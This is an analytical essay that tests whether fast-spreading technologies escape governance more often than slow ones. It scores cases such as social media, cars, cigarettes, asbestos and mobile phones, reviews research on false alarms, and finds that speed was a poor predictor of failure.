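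American courts moved faster in 2026. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube, a day after a New Mexico verdict that campaigners also welcomed (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, blamed a childhood addiction to the companies' platforms for making her mental health worse. The jury decided that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment (AP, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

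In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month's revenue, to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed its sites to addict children and hidden the harm. It also promised changes including a hard cap on children's daily use, no notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on displaying "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A federal judge soon approved the deal with the 29 states in the case before her (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

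A second Los Angeles trial, over two more teenagers, ended before opening statements when TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled on confidential terms. A child safety campaigner quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) thinks Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. If so, settling also keeps those documents from researchers who want to know what the companies found out about their users.

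There is no good evidence yet on whether the verdicts and settlements have made children safer. They have made harm more expensive for the companies, as the liability law of 1908 did for American railways. Counting railwaymen's deaths before and after that law was easy, but telling whether a cap on daily use has prevented any depression will be harder. A jury's decision about one woman is also weak evidence of social media's average effect on millions of others.

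### Scoring social media

The score depends on how one reads the contested evidence.

| | Sceptical reading | Critical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, about 10,000 deaths | Facebook responsible for 1%, or 100 deaths: score 1 | Facebook responsible for 10%, or 1,000 deaths: score 2 |
| Young people's mental health | No deaths attributable: score 0 | Some of the rise in American youth suicide attributable: score 2 |
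| Polarisation | No measurable loss: score 0 | No study attributes deaths or a loss of output to it: score 0 |

The 10% for Myanmar is borrowed from the Rwandan estimate and only just reaches the threshold for a score of 2. The 1% is an equally rough guess, but the UN mission called social media's role significant, so a share of zero would be hard to defend.

The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021. If it rose steadily, about 20,000 more of them died by suicide than would have at the 2007 rate. Causing 5% of those extra deaths would be enough to give social media a score of 2, but causing all of them would not be enough for a 3. No published study attributes a specific number of these deaths to social media, so they do not count under the scoring rules. The critical reading therefore depends on Myanmar. Meta's settlement does not count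 either, because it reflects what Meta would pay to avoid a trial. At about 0.06% of a year's American output, it would fall below the threshold anyway.

If later research attributes many of the suicides to social media, the score would stay at 2 but the type of failure would change to overrun. This is because most teenagers had accounts before there was strong evidence of harm, and nobody has yet shown that any remedy works. Any result that depends on the critical reading should therefore also be checked with social media classified as an overrun.

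Social media had a growth duration of about 10 years. Contemporaries warned about its speed, but they mostly meant how fast messages and rumours travelled. The severity score is 1 on the sceptical reading, that governance did not fail, and 2 on the critical reading, that it failed through neglect.

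## Fast technologies that did little harm and slow ones that did much

Railways, the telegraph, radio, synthetic chemicals, high-frequency trading and social media are famous partly because they frightened people, which makes them a biased sample. A product that kills slowly and stops seeming new may never come up in discussions of technological change. Few people think of the cigarette as a technology that escaped control, though it has killed more people than any of those six.

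A fairer comparison sorts technologies by speed before looking at their harm. It must include only technologies that have finished most of their growth, so that their final level is not a guess, and the line between fast and slow must come from someone who was not thinking about harm. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) provides such a line. To study how fast climate technologies might spread, it fitted logistic curves to the growth of many technologies in many countries. The 1,750 good fits it kept had a median growth duration of 27.5 years.

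By that standard cars, catalytic converters, mobile phones and penicillin were fast, while cigarettes, asbestos and landline telephones were slow. These seven were chosen with some of their harms already known, such as deaths from cigarettes, so they cannot show how common each combination of speed and harm is.

### Cars

Cars replaced horses on American roads with a growth duration of 12 years, which Grubler calls fast enough to traumatise oat growers and blacksmiths. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) reports that car ownership took 74 years to go from about 10% to 90% of American households, which would put cars in the slow group instead. The 12-year figure suits this test better because it measures how quickly motor traffic took over the streets, where people were dying.

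The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives yearly figures for almost the whole history of the American car.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,523 | 3.25 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
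| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Driving became much safer long before Congress regulated the design of cars. Deaths per mile driven fell by 88% between 1909 and 1966, as towns installed traffic lights, states began testing drivers, and engineers improved roads and brakes. But Americans drove so much more that total deaths kept growing.

People could see that cars were dangerous. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device on every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal and voters rejected it. By the 1950s researchers also understood that many people died in crashes because they were thrown against the steering column or dashboard, or out of the car. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options on its 1956 models, but the industry generally preferred to blame drivers. After the lawyer Ralph Nader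 attacked car makers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee.

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, ten years after Ford's belts and 43 after the Cincinnati petition. The death rate had risen slightly over the previous five years, and it fell by 41% over the next ten. An oil crisis and a lower national speed limit also contributed to the fall, helping to cut the rate from 4.20 to 3.60 between 1973 and 1974.

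Counting from Ford's belts, the dating rule puts the cutoff in 1961. Between 1962 and 1984, when New York became the first state to require people to wear belts, 1.12 million Americans died on the roads. If belts and safer interiors could have saved just one in ten of them, more than 100,000 deaths were preventable, which gives a score of 3. About two-thirds of the four million American road deaths up to 2024 came after 1961, so the failure was mainly neglect, though belts would have prevented a smaller share of the recent deaths. Fewer than 15% of the four million came before 1940, by which time cars had replaced horses, so the speed of that replacement explains little of the toll.

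### Catalytic converters, mobile phones and penicillin

A catalytic converter turns most of the carbon monoxide and other pollutants in a car's exhaust into less harmful gases. It spread through the American car fleet with a growth duration of 12 years, the same time cars took to replace horses. Grubler attributes this to horses and cars both having working lives of about ten to twelve years, so owners replaced them at about the same rate. The figure reflects how often people needed a new vehicle, and it would have been the same whether the new vehicle saved lives or caused deaths.

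The catalytic converter, which scores 0, spread because of regulation. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants, and manufacturers protested that the deadline was too soon. In 1975 the EPA postponed tighter limits for a year, partly because it feared that converters would produce a dangerous mist of sulphuric acid along busy roads. Tests that autumn found much less acid than the agency had predicted. Converters also stop working if the fuel contains lead, so they helped to drive leaded petrol off the market.

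Mobile phones took 11 years to reach the first 10% of American households and only seven more to reach 50%, according to growth rates in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017). Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, the rise from 10% to 90% should take about 14 years. *Subscribership and Penetration*, a report by the FCC, the American communications regulator, shows an increase from 34.5 subscribers per 100 people in 2000 to 80.7 in 2007, which implies 15 years for the same rise if the ceiling is one phone per person.

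The main fear about mobile phones was that their radio waves cause brain cancer. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, rated these waves "possibly carcinogenic". A later review for the WHO, led by Ken Karipidis of the Australian radiation safety agency ARPANSA, found no association between mobile phones and head cancers (ARPANSA, 2024). MATR's *Study Finds No Link Between Cell Phones and Brain Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that the review covered 63 observational studies and found no increase even after ten years of use. A second review, in 2025, found no association with leukaemia, lymphoma, or thyroid and mouth cancers.

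Some scientists remain unconvinced. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that the reviews give no assurance of safety. The critics' best evidence comes from animal studies. IARC's advisers have cited this evidence in recommending a new evaluation, according to EHN's *WHO-backed reviews on wireless health effects fail to assure safety, scientists warn*. In a large American government experiment, male rats exposed for nine hours a day over two years developed more heart tumours. But the radiation covered their whole bodies at high doses, and the exposed rats lived longer than the unexposed ones. Brain cancer has not become noticeably more common as billions of people have taken up phones. A large effect is therefore very unlikely, though a small or very delayed one is harder to rule out.

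Phones have done more harm on the roads. American officials record roughly 400 deaths a year in crashes where a driver was distracted by a phone, or about 6,000 over 15 years. Many states ban hand-held phones at the wheel, but studies have found that these bans have small and inconsistent effects on crashes. Better controls would probably have prevented fewer than one in six of these deaths, in which case mobile phones score 1. Otherwise they score 2.

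Penicillin was faster still. American companies made about 21 billion units in 1943, nearly 7 trillion in 1945 and more than 130 trillion in 1949. Nobody seems to have published a growth duration, but these figures suggest about five years. Its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, warned in 1945 that people who took too little would breed resistant bacteria. In one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

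Resistance to antibiotics of all kinds caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019. That estimate compares patients who had resistant infections with similar patients whose infections drugs could cure, so it measures how much of the benefit of antibiotics people have lost. It does not mean that patients are worse off than they were before penicillin, so penicillin scores 0, leaving aside side effects such as allergic reactions, which doctors knowingly weigh against the infection. A score of 3, for neglect, would also be reasonable, because doctors and farmers wasted a shared resource after Fleming had told them how to protect it.

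### Cigarettes and asbestos

Cigarettes and asbestos both spread more slowly than the median technology, and both killed people decades after they were first exposed.

| | Cigarettes | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | 1950, for lung cancer | 1930, for lung scarring |
| Peak use | 1963 (US, per adult) | About 1977 (world output) |
| Effective control | Gradual, from the mid-1960s; global treaty in force in 2005 | National bans, mostly from the 1980s; Britain in 1999, the US in 2024 |
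| Estimated deaths worldwide | About 100 million in the 20th century, and over 7 million a year now | Over 200,000 a year |

The average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, the peak year. Consumption passed a tenth of that peak in about 1916 and nine-tenths in about 1958, so the growth duration was about 42 years. Reformers objected early and 15 states banned cigarette sales for a time, but mostly on moral grounds. The last ban had ended by 1927. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so deaths from it among American men did not peak until about 1990, more than 25 years after smoking did.

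In 1950 British and American researchers independently found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. The tobacco companies responded in 1954 with newspaper advertisements that questioned the evidence and promised to co-operate with health officials. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for half a century. Britain banned cigarette advertisements from television in 1965, which shows that a government could act, so the cutoff is 1970 at the latest. Smoking has killed more than 20 million Americans since 1965. If better controls would have saved even one in a hundred of them, that is at least 200,000 lives, twice the number needed for a score of 3.

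Asbestos is a clearer case of neglect, because the evidence came before most of the growth. In 1930 British government investigators reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. In 1931 Britain required factories to control the dust, which puts the cutoff in 1936. World output passed a tenth of its eventual peak in about 1937 and nine-tenths in about 1975, a growth duration of about 38 years. Well over nine-tenths of all the asbestos ever mined was therefore extracted after the cutoff.

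The British rules covered only certain factory processes, while many later victims worked in shipyards and on building sites. Researchers did not firmly link asbestos to lung cancer until 1955 or to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, until 1960. But manufacturers had little interest in finding out. The president of one American company wrote to another in 1935 that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Even if stricter controls would have saved only one victim in twenty, the toll over a few decades gives a score of 3.

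### The landline telephone

The landline telephone spread more slowly than either cigarettes or asbestos, taking 66 years to go from about 10% to 90% of American households. *Selected Communications Media*, a Census Bureau table, shows that the share of households with a telephone fell from 41.6% in 1929 to 31.3% in 1933, during the Depression, and did not recover until 1942. Farmers gave up their telephones in especially large numbers. *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that a million fewer farms had one in 1940 than in 1920. Telephone companies noticed that more Americans were buying cars than telephones and changed their advertising, according to a *Book Review* of Claude Fischer's history *America Calling*.

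The telephone spread slowly because many people could not afford it or wanted other things more. Nobody used the extra time to make it safer, but it still did little harm. AT&T's monopoly worried Americans who distrusted big national companies, but the government regulated its prices and broke up the company in 1984. The telephone scores 0, or perhaps 1 if high prices cost customers enough, and neither score would indicate a governance failure.

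### Slow harm and resistance from manufacturers

Cigarettes have by far the largest death toll of the seven. Their harm was slow to show, and their makers fought the evidence once it appeared. The same was true of asbestos. The long delay between exposure and disease gave companies years to dispute the cause of any particular death.

Cars fit this pattern less well, because a road death is obvious at once. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, several times as many as asbestos. A delay before harm appears can therefore make neglect easier, but it isn't necessary. Manufacturers resisted regulation in all three cases. The makers of cars with catalytic converters also resisted it but lost, so a government can overcome resistance if it sets a deadline and mostly keeps to it.

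Fast technologies may seem benign partly because many have had less time to reveal slow harm. Greene and colleagues find that newer technologies spread faster, so any group of fast technologies will tend to be recent. The median growth duration fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in their data, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. Half of American households had a mobile phone by about 2001, but mesothelioma usually appears more than thirty years after exposure to asbestos. If phones caused a cancer that took as long to appear, most cases would not have appeared yet, and a study of people who had used phones for ten years would miss it.

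The objection is much weaker for penicillin, in mass use for about 80 years, and for catalytic converters, on American roads for about 50. Penicillin's slower harm has already appeared. The low score for mobile phones should remain provisional for another decade or two, but there is no similar reason to doubt the score for converters.

### Scoring the comparison technologies

In the two-by-two test, box A holds fast technologies that failed, B holds fast ones that did not, C holds slow ones that failed, and D holds slow ones that did not.

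| Technology | Box | Growth duration | Did contemporaries warn about speed? | Type of failure | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | A | 12 years | Yes, mostly about how fast people drove | Neglect | 3 |
| Mobile phones | B | About 14 years | No, they warned about radiation | None | 1 |
| Penicillin | B | About 5 years | No, they warned about resistance | None | 0 (3, for neglect, if resistance counts as harm) |
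| Catalytic converters | B | 12 years | Yes, manufacturers said the deadline was too soon | None | 0 |
| Cigarettes | C | About 42 years | No, they warned about morals and health | Neglect | 3 |
| Asbestos | C | About 38 years | No, they warned about dust | Neglect | 3 |
| Landline telephones | D | 66 years | No, they warned about monopoly | None | 0 |

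## How often warnings about new technology proved right

Every technology considered so far had critics, including the ones that did little harm. The table below separates the critics' warnings about speed from their fears of a specific harm. Radio appears twice because interference and propaganda had different outcomes.

| Case | Warned about speed? | Specific fear | Did it come true? | Severity score |
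|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes, of trains and of building | Trains unable to stop in time | Yes | 2 |
| Telegraph | Yes, of messages | Nervous exhaustion | No good evidence | 0 (or 3) |
| Radio: interference | Yes, of spread | Disorder on the air | Yes | 1 |
| Radio: propaganda | No | Political control of stations | Yes | 2 |
| Chlorine as a weapon | No | Gas in war | Yes | 2 |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, of spread | Gradual poisoning | Yes | 3 |
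| CFCs | No | Loss of ozone | Yes | 3 |
| Thalidomide | No | Nerve damage | Yes, but birth defects did more harm | 2 |
| PFAS | No | Persistence and toxicity | Yes | 3 |
| High-frequency trading | Yes, of trades | Runaway programs | Yes | 1 |
| Social media | Yes, of messages | Incitement in Myanmar | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| Cars | Yes, of driving | Road deaths | Yes | 3 |
| Mobile phones | No | Brain cancer | No, on present evidence | 1 |
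| Penicillin | No | Resistant bacteria | Yes | 0 (or 3) |
| Catalytic converters | Yes, of the deadline | Sulphuric acid mist | No | 0 |
| Cigarettes | No | Lung cancer | Yes | 3 |
| Asbestos | No | Lung disease | Yes | 3 |
| Landline telephones | No | Monopoly | Yes | 0 |

If social media gets the lower score, ten of the 18 cases were governance failures.

| | Failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
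| Warned about speed | 3 | 5 |
| No warning about speed | 7 | 3 |

Three of the 10 failures had a speed warning (a hit rate of 30%), as did 5 of the 8 non-failures (a false-alarm rate of 63%). A useful warning would have a hit rate well above its false-alarm rate. Scoring social media as a failure changes the rates to 36% and 57%. The scores for the telegraph and penicillin are also disputed, but no combination of the disputed scores raises the hit rate above the false-alarm rate.

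Eighteen cases are too few to show that technologies that drew speed warnings were less likely to escape control. If the eight warnings had been assigned to the cases at random, three or fewer would have matched failures about 18% of the time. The false-alarm rate also includes the warnings about radio interference and trading programs, although the harm critics feared did occur on a small scale. Still, the cases show no sign of the strong link that the pacing problem predicts.

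Only three of these critics, Peel, Hoover and Henderson, warned that a technology was spreading too fast, and only Henderson connected the spread to the harm that made the technology a failure. Peel worried about wages and capital, whereas the railways' score is based on deaths.

Specific fears seem to have a much better record. Somebody predicted the main harm in nine of the ten failures, all except thalidomide, and the fears in the table came true in 15 of the 18 cases. But this record is partly hindsight, because critics made many predictions about each technology, and it is easy to remember the inspectors' concern about brakes and forget the dread of tunnels. A fairer test would use a list of warnings chosen without regard to whether they came true.

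### Thirty-one public alarms

Edward Lawless identified 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. About 30 years later, the sociologist Allan Mazur reexamined them and judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. These figures come from *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published it.

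Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more often true if they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. There were exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which proved right even though she wrote as a journalist when the public was already alarmed about chemicals.

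Lawless's list contains only warnings that became public controversies, so it would have missed the early findings on PFAS, which stayed in company files. A review quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book points out that no comparable study exists of warnings that nobody publicised or heeded but that later proved true.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) took the opposite approach and collected warnings that people had ignored. Experts on each hazard identified when the first warnings came, how people used them and what harm the delay did. The 14 cases cannot show how often warnings proved right, because the editors chose them as failures to act. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

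In the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few sources, including Mazur's book and the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

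They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
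| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is under 5%, but the figure is low partly because the definition excludes alarms that didn't lead to government restrictions. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, yet it is left out because no government restricted the vaccine. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the share to 15 of the 43 cases with a settled answer, or 35%, which is too high because one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure its users. None of these figures applies to warnings in general, since the list contains only alleged false alarms.

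Two of the four genuine false alarms, over swine flu and a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight, were not about new technology. The other two were about irradiated food and saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign shows that precaution can hurt people. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was clearly more common among vaccinated people.

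Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the review as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that it labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. The published list partly supports his objection, because it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts.

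The judges also took a side in the debate. Hansen was on the editorial team of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, which openly favours precaution. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in that report, attributes much of the opposition to "vested interests". The people who compiled the original lists of scares took sides too. Hansen and Tickner admitted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published all 88 verdicts so that others could check them. Mazur, for example, judged the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner called the evidence unsettled.

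The review therefore provides good evidence that the critics' examples were weaker than they claimed, but little evidence that false alarms are rare. Mazur's figure of 13 in 31 is a better guide to how common false alarms are, at least among warnings that reach the newspapers.

### The same fears about each new medium

Fears about children and the media may have proved right less often than average. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, compares her claim with later ones about comics, television, video games and social media.

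Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle of worry about new media into four stages. People begin to worry about a new medium, often because they link it to some other social change. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, then ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory, so they start again with the crude question of whether the medium harms children as a group. Before they get to better questions, such as which children are harmed and by what content, a newer medium arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

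Orben's account explains why similar fears recur, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. According to Orben, the earlier arguments ended because people lost interest, not because evidence settled them. The director of an American child-study association had noticed the pattern by 1935, and her list of inventions that had alarmed parents included the car. Car crashes killed more than a million Americans over the next few decades. Orben also accepts that governments may sometimes have to act before there is enough evidence, because a technology can be hard to change by the time there is.

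*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pattern would repeat with the chatbot ChatGPT. The study surveyed a Dutch sample repeatedly after ChatGPT's release and used software to analyse Dutch news coverage. People heard about ChatGPT quickly, but neither the news nor the survey showed clear signs of panic, and following the news did not ultimately affect what people thought of ChatGPT's impact on society. The study covers one product in one country, and the pattern mostly concerns children's leisure, but the findings suggest that a new medium can spread fast without causing a panic.

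### Asilomar and warnings that people heed

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

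In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the research.

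It is hard to say whether the warning was right, because the result would look the same if the precautions had worked or if there had never been any danger. Suppose the danger was as likely to be real as not, a real danger would certainly have caused a disaster without precautions, and the precautions had a 90% chance of preventing it. After a period without disaster, the probability that the danger was real is

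(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

It has hardly fallen from 50%. If scientists had taken no precautions, the same quiet period would have reduced it to zero.

Since the rules were relaxed, laboratories all over the world have used recombinant DNA for decades under much weaker controls. In 1979 American government scientists tested the fear directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried DNA from a tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The fear was probably unfounded for ordinary experiments, but there is less evidence about the experiments that the meeting ruled out.

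Comparing countries can also help show whether a warning was right. Without West Germany's example, the American delay over thalidomide might have looked like needless bureaucracy. The millennium bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, is harder to judge. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions it as a possible false alarm for the European Environment Agency to examine. Countries that spent little on repairs had few serious failures, but they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed.

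The count of speed warnings has the same problem. Congress passed a new radio law in 1927, and regulators tightened controls on trading programs after 2010, so these warnings may have helped to keep the harm small. Counting both cases as failures gives a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Counting social media as a failure too changes the rates to 46% and 40%, so speed warnings were little better than chance even on this generous count.

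### Warnings that named a mechanism

Warnings about speed were more often right when the people making them explained how speed would hurt someone. The railway inspectors did this, as did Cincinnati's petitioners against fast cars, Henderson in his warning about leaded petrol, and Clark in hers about trading programs. The harm followed in all four cases, and governance failed in three.

The speed warnings about the telegraph, radio, social media and catalytic converters were more general, and none of those cases is a clear failure. The World Economic Forum came closest to describing a mechanism when it warned about false rumours online, and a year later a rumour on Facebook set off the Mandalay riots. Eight cases sorted with the outcomes already known cannot prove a rule, but the difference is large.

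Some warnings named a specific mechanism and still did not prove right, including those about saccharin, acid from catalytic converters and radiation from phones, and those that led to Asilomar. They relied on animal experiments, predictions or theory, whereas the warnings about lead and asbestos came after lead had killed refinery workers and asbestos had scarred factory workers' lungs. Among these cases, warnings based on harm that people had already suffered have the best record. But waiting for such evidence would have been a mistake with CFCs, because chemists correctly predicted the damage 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

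A specific warning also gives people something to check or fix, such as a train's brakes. The critics who complained in 1858 that news travelled too fast suggested nothing useful that a government or telegraph company could have done.

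## Does speed of spread separate the failures from the rest?

Critics who warned about speed mostly picked the wrong technologies, but speed could still be dangerous if they were bad at judging it. Comparing growth durations tests more directly whether fast technologies failed more often than slow ones.

### How long technologies take

Grubler collected 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States, from canals to literacy. Their growth durations averaged 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42. Durations of 15 to 30 years were the most common, but some changes took two or three centuries, which raised the average. The average also depends on the choice of cases. It was 57.5 years for a smaller set of 117 that Grubler and his colleagues had studied themselves.

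Greene and colleagues found a median spread time of 27.5 years in national records of 112 technologies, but different kinds spread at very different speeds. Their steepness figures imply a median of about 55 years for infrastructure, 37 for transport, 34 for household appliances and 17 for digital technology. Spread times also differ by date, with medians of 44 years for the oldest technology and 7.2 for the newest.

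Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, instead measured adoption lags in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026). An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, however few people use it there. They adapted a method from Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) and applied it to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They report that lags fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000.

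Adoption lags are a poor substitute for growth durations. A technology can arrive early and then spread slowly, and Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries were getting new technologies sooner but falling further behind rich ones in how much they used them. Lags also fall partly because the data end in 2023 and leave out countries that have not yet adopted a technology. Fourth-generation mobile networks date from 2009, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years for them.

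### Are technologies spreading faster?

Grubler thought that individual technologies were not spreading faster than in the past, "other things being equal". The average rate of change across his cases tended to rise over time, but he suggested that this could be because many more technologies were in use, especially short-lived ones. He also showed that diffusion can be fast without modern communications. When English farm workers smashed threshing machines in 1830, the total number of attacks rose from 10% to 90% of its final level in 13 days.

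Greene and colleagues seem to contradict him, but much of the difference comes from the phrase "other things being equal". Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, studied 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 had an estimated growth duration of 13.8 years, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. Rising incomes, unemployment, demographic changes and differences between the products accounted for almost all of the variation, and no trend toward faster growth remained once he allowed for them.

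This does not fully settle the matter. Greene and colleagues still found a trend after allowing for a technology's size and cost, its use of materials and its lifetime, though they allowed for only one of these at a time. None of their models explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Their spread times for the newest technologies may also be too low, because slow ones are likely to be missing. A product that first went on sale in 2011 and needed 44 years to spread would hardly show a clear S-curve yet.

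The popular version of this dispute is about charts of adoption curves that get steeper towards the present. Pew Research Center (2014) reproduced one that *The Economist* had made with data from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the trend to continue until human and machine intelligence merge in about 2045. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticised a similar chart that counted the years from a technology's invention until a quarter of people used it. That count depends heavily on what counts as the invention.

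*The Illusion of Acceleration*, an essay on the blog Reaction Wheel, compares how long three products took to go from 25% to 75% of American homes. Radio took 6 years, television 5 and the personal computer 15. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% takes exactly twice as long, so the growth durations would be about 12, 10 and 30 years. The conversion is rough, since the census figures for radio gave 18 to 20 years, but the computer was clearly the slowest of the three. The essay argues that adoption is slow at the start of each wave of technology and fast at the end, when people already have the wiring, habits and skills that a new product needs. For example, by 1971, seven years after the electric knife was invented, about a third of American homes had one.

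Observational Epidemiology (2012), a statistics blog, points out that expensive, heavy goods such as dishwashers have always spread slowly, and that recent charts include more small items. The steepest curve on the chart it examined was for the video recorder, which was already more than thirty years old.

Even lists meant to show that adoption is accelerating do not always show it. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, landline telephones took 60 years to reach 80% adoption, electric power 33, colour television 15 and social media 12. But the internet took 23 years to go from 10% to 88% of homes, according to P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time*, a wiki page and a weak source. Colour television took only 19 years to go from about 10% to 90%, according to Tech Brew.

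ITIF (2019), an American think tank that promotes innovation, complained that belief in ever-faster change encourages people to demand a slowdown. But even if technologies are spreading faster, the fast ones are not necessarily more dangerous.

### Fourteen technologies

This test includes only technologies whose growth duration is reasonably reliable. It excludes chlorine, because its figure describes its spread between armies; thalidomide, because its maker withdrew it after four years; and PFAS, because its figure could be wrong by a decade. Of the other 14, seven are failures and seven are not. This count treats radio as a failure because of its role in the Rwandan genocide, and uses the lower of social media's two scores.

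| Technology | Growth duration (years) | Severity score | Non-failures that spread more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | | | |
| Leaded petrol | 10 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Cars | 12 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Radio | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| CFCs | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Asbestos | 38 | 3 | 2 |
| Cigarettes | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| Railways | 55 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Non-failures** | | | |
| Penicillin | 5 | 0 | – |
| High-frequency trading | 5.5 | 1 | – |
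| Social media | 10 | 1 | – |
| Catalytic converters | 12 | 0 | – |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 1 | – |
| Telegraph | 55 | 0 | – |
| Landline telephones | 66 | 0 | – |

The last column gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a failure spread faster than a non-failure. Seven failures and seven non-failures make 49 pairs. Leaded petrol, for example, spread faster than catalytic converters, mobile phones, the telegraph and landlines, and tied with social media, which counts as half. The column adds up to 17.5, so

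AUC = 17.5 / 49 ≈ 0.36.

In this set, the failures tended to spread more slowly than the other technologies. If the pacing problem held, the AUC would be well above 0.5, the value at which speed is useless as a guide.

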